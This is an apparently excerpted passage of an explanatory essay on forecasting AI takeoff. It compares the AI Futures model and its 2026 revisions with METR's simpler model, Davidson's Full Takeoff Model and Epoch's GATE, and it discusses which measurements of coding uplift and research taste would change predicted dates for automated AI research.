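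The calculation counts better judgment as extra labor, which may make the forecast look less plausible than it is. If AI chose experiments five times as valuable, research would go five times as fast on the same chips. A multiplier of 25 would then need an uplift of only 19 from everything else. The main question in Kokotajlo and Lifland's next model is how far better judgment can make up for the shortage of chips.

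### The AI Futures model and its revisions

The AI Futures model, released at the end of December 2025, replaced the fixed multipliers with a simulation in which computing power grows and experiments use it up. It treats coding and research taste separately. Lifland told AXRP that in the model, unlimited coding labor alone would make software research only about 15 times as fast, because researchers would still have the same chips and the same taste. Gains from better taste are not capped as early, because doubling taste doubles the value of every experiment.

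Each tenfold gain in software efficiency improves taste enough to multiply research effort by 10^M, while the next tenfold gain requires 10^β times as much accumulated research. Taste alone therefore makes progress accelerate if M is greater than β, or equivalently if M/β is above 1, the same threshold that applies to the returns parameter r. If β is 1 and M is 1.2, research becomes 16 times as effective and the next gain needs ten times as much of it, so the gain takes about 40% less time. If M is 0.8 instead, research becomes only 6.3 times as effective, and the gain takes about 60% longer.

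Lifland and colleagues estimate β from the history of AI progress since the 2010s. For M, they combine surveys about how much taste varies among researchers with data on how quickly AI has moved from ordinary to expert performance in other fields. With Lifland's original settings, taste alone didn't produce acceleration in the median case, where each doubling of the R&D speedup took about 20% longer than the one before. Successive doublings got faster in 38% of the simulations.

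The new model also corrected an error in AI 2027's separate forecast of when superhuman coders would arrive. That forecast assumed that if AI doubled the pace of research, progress would stay twice as fast, but faster researchers also reach the harder problems sooner. The takeoff forecast avoided this error by comparing people and AI on the same stretch of research. With Lifland's settings, the new model put the arrival of superhuman coders up to five years later than the old model did. About two of the five years came from estimating a smaller effect of partial automation, and about one from counting computing power for experiments.

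Lifland now estimates a median of about two years from full automation of coding to superintelligence, with a roughly 20% chance that it takes more than ten. A one-year takeoff remains quite possible under this forecast, but a slow one is much more plausible than in AI 2027.

The AI Futures model's added detail hasn't made its forecast robust. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the model and offers an alternative with eight. It particularly criticizes the larger model's dependence on one parameter, which controls whether the length of tasks AI can do grows faster than exponentially. Changing that parameter could move the predicted date for the automation of coding from 2028 to 2049.

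AI Futures Project's forecasters have revised their estimates at least twice in 2026. Their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave earlier dates for the Automated Coder, the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had concluded that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months instead of every 5.5, and Kokotajlo had also lowered the task length required for an Automated Coder from three years to one.

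The next update changed the forecasting method more than the forecast dates. AI Futures Project was unsure which task length, if any, corresponds to an Automated Coder, so it added forecasts based on revenue and coding uplift, the speedup AI gives software engineers. It gives coding uplift the most weight. The update also accounted for the time a laboratory needs to train new models before it can benefit from better algorithms, which made the forecast takeoff somewhat slower.

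### Models of the wider economy

Tom Davidson's 2023 Full Takeoff Model, which readers can try in Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, treats automation as gradual. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives separate CES formulas for ordinary goods and services, hardware research and software research. Tasks that AI can't yet do can therefore hold back the rest, as in Amdahl's law, but the supply of chips can grow and the chips can improve.

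Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) builds on Davidson's model and adds adjustment costs, which make it expensive to expand computing capacity or other capital quickly. Better software directly helps with further research in Davidson's model, whereas software research in GATE depends on investment, which competes with other uses of the world's income. As a result, takeoff is slower in GATE, according to *AI 2027*, although AI reaches high levels of automation slightly sooner. GATE's default settings also cap software efficiency at 10,000 times today's level, compared with a trillion times in Davidson's model.

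Both models are more useful for the years before AI research is fully automated, when people still do some of the work and companies are still building data centers. Neither is meant to give reliable predictions after that point, when most of AI 2027's takeoff happens.

### Measurements that would move the forecasts

In Greenblatt's April forecast for Redwood Research, learning that uplift at Anthropic was 4, instead of the estimated 1.55, would have made the median arrival of the Automated Coder about 2.7 years earlier. It would also have cut the median time until AI matched human researchers at AI R&D from five years to about 2.5, so the time between the two medians would hardly have changed, going from 1 year to 1.2. High uplift today is therefore mainly evidence that takeoff will start soon, and much weaker evidence about how fast it will go.

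Most later estimates of uplift are above Greenblatt's April guess of 1.55. Kwa estimates that uplift from coding agents alone was above 2 in the second quarter, and METR's October assessment implies about 4.2 by Greenblatt's rule. Some increase would be expected because AI improved between April and October. If the part of uplift above 1 started at 0.55 in April and doubled every five months, uplift would have reached about 2.3 by October. Reaching 4.2 would have required doubling roughly every two and a half months. Unless METR's estimate is much too high, either Greenblatt's April guess was too low or uplift has grown very quickly, and both are reasons to expect an Automated Coder sooner.

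This sensitivity is easy to calculate in the simple version of AI Futures Project's uplift forecast. Kokotajlo estimates that coding uplift is 2, that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Growing that part from 1 to 19 would take about 21 months. It would take about 13 months if coding uplift were already 4, and about 33 if it were only 1.2. Shortening the doubling time to three and a half months would have nearly as large an effect as raising current uplift to 4, so a series of comparable measurements would be more useful than one very good one.

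Checking AI 2027's multipliers requires measuring the speed of research as a whole. METR's October assessment implies an R&D speedup of about 2.2 at Anthropic, if two-thirds of progress comes from software. The scenario had a multiplier of 1.5 in early 2026 and 5 by March 2027, so actual progress is probably somewhat behind it. The AI Futures Project similarly estimates that events are moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace.

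The higher multipliers depend more on how much large amounts of labor speed up research. If uplift reached 19 at a laboratory with no more chips than before, research would go five times as fast under Greenblatt's rule. If research went only three times as fast, the labor exponent would be about 0.37, and a multiplier of 25 would need an uplift of more than 5,000 instead of 350. Detecting this difference would require measuring research output as well as uplift.

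The most important measurement for the length of takeoff in the AI Futures model is how quickly research taste improves as AI becomes more capable. AI Futures Project names this rate as the main reason Kokotajlo and Lifland disagree about takeoff once coding is automated. Lifland told AXRP that hardly anyone had studied it publicly, and suggested testing how well AI predicts the results of experiments. An unpublished evaluation has since found that Claude Opus 5 matches human experts on research problems whose answers can be checked. In response, Lifland raised the estimated rate by about a tenth. The change was probably small because such problems leave out much of research taste.

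In the discussion of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, one of the forecasters says that clear evidence of task lengths growing faster than exponentially would also make their timelines much shorter. That evidence would mostly affect the forecast date of automation. Forecasts from Davidson's model and GATE would change more with the share of tasks that AI takes over, and GATE's would also change with how quickly companies can turn investment into working data centers.

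Newman proposed tracking how many research tasks AI speeds up. A modest speedup across a growing range of tasks would count against the bottleneck objection. A huge speedup confined to a few tasks, or no drop in the supervision they need, would support it. Anthropic's automation index has moved in AI 2027's favor, but its categories are broad, so it could easily miss a few hard-to-automate activities that take 1% of the effort.
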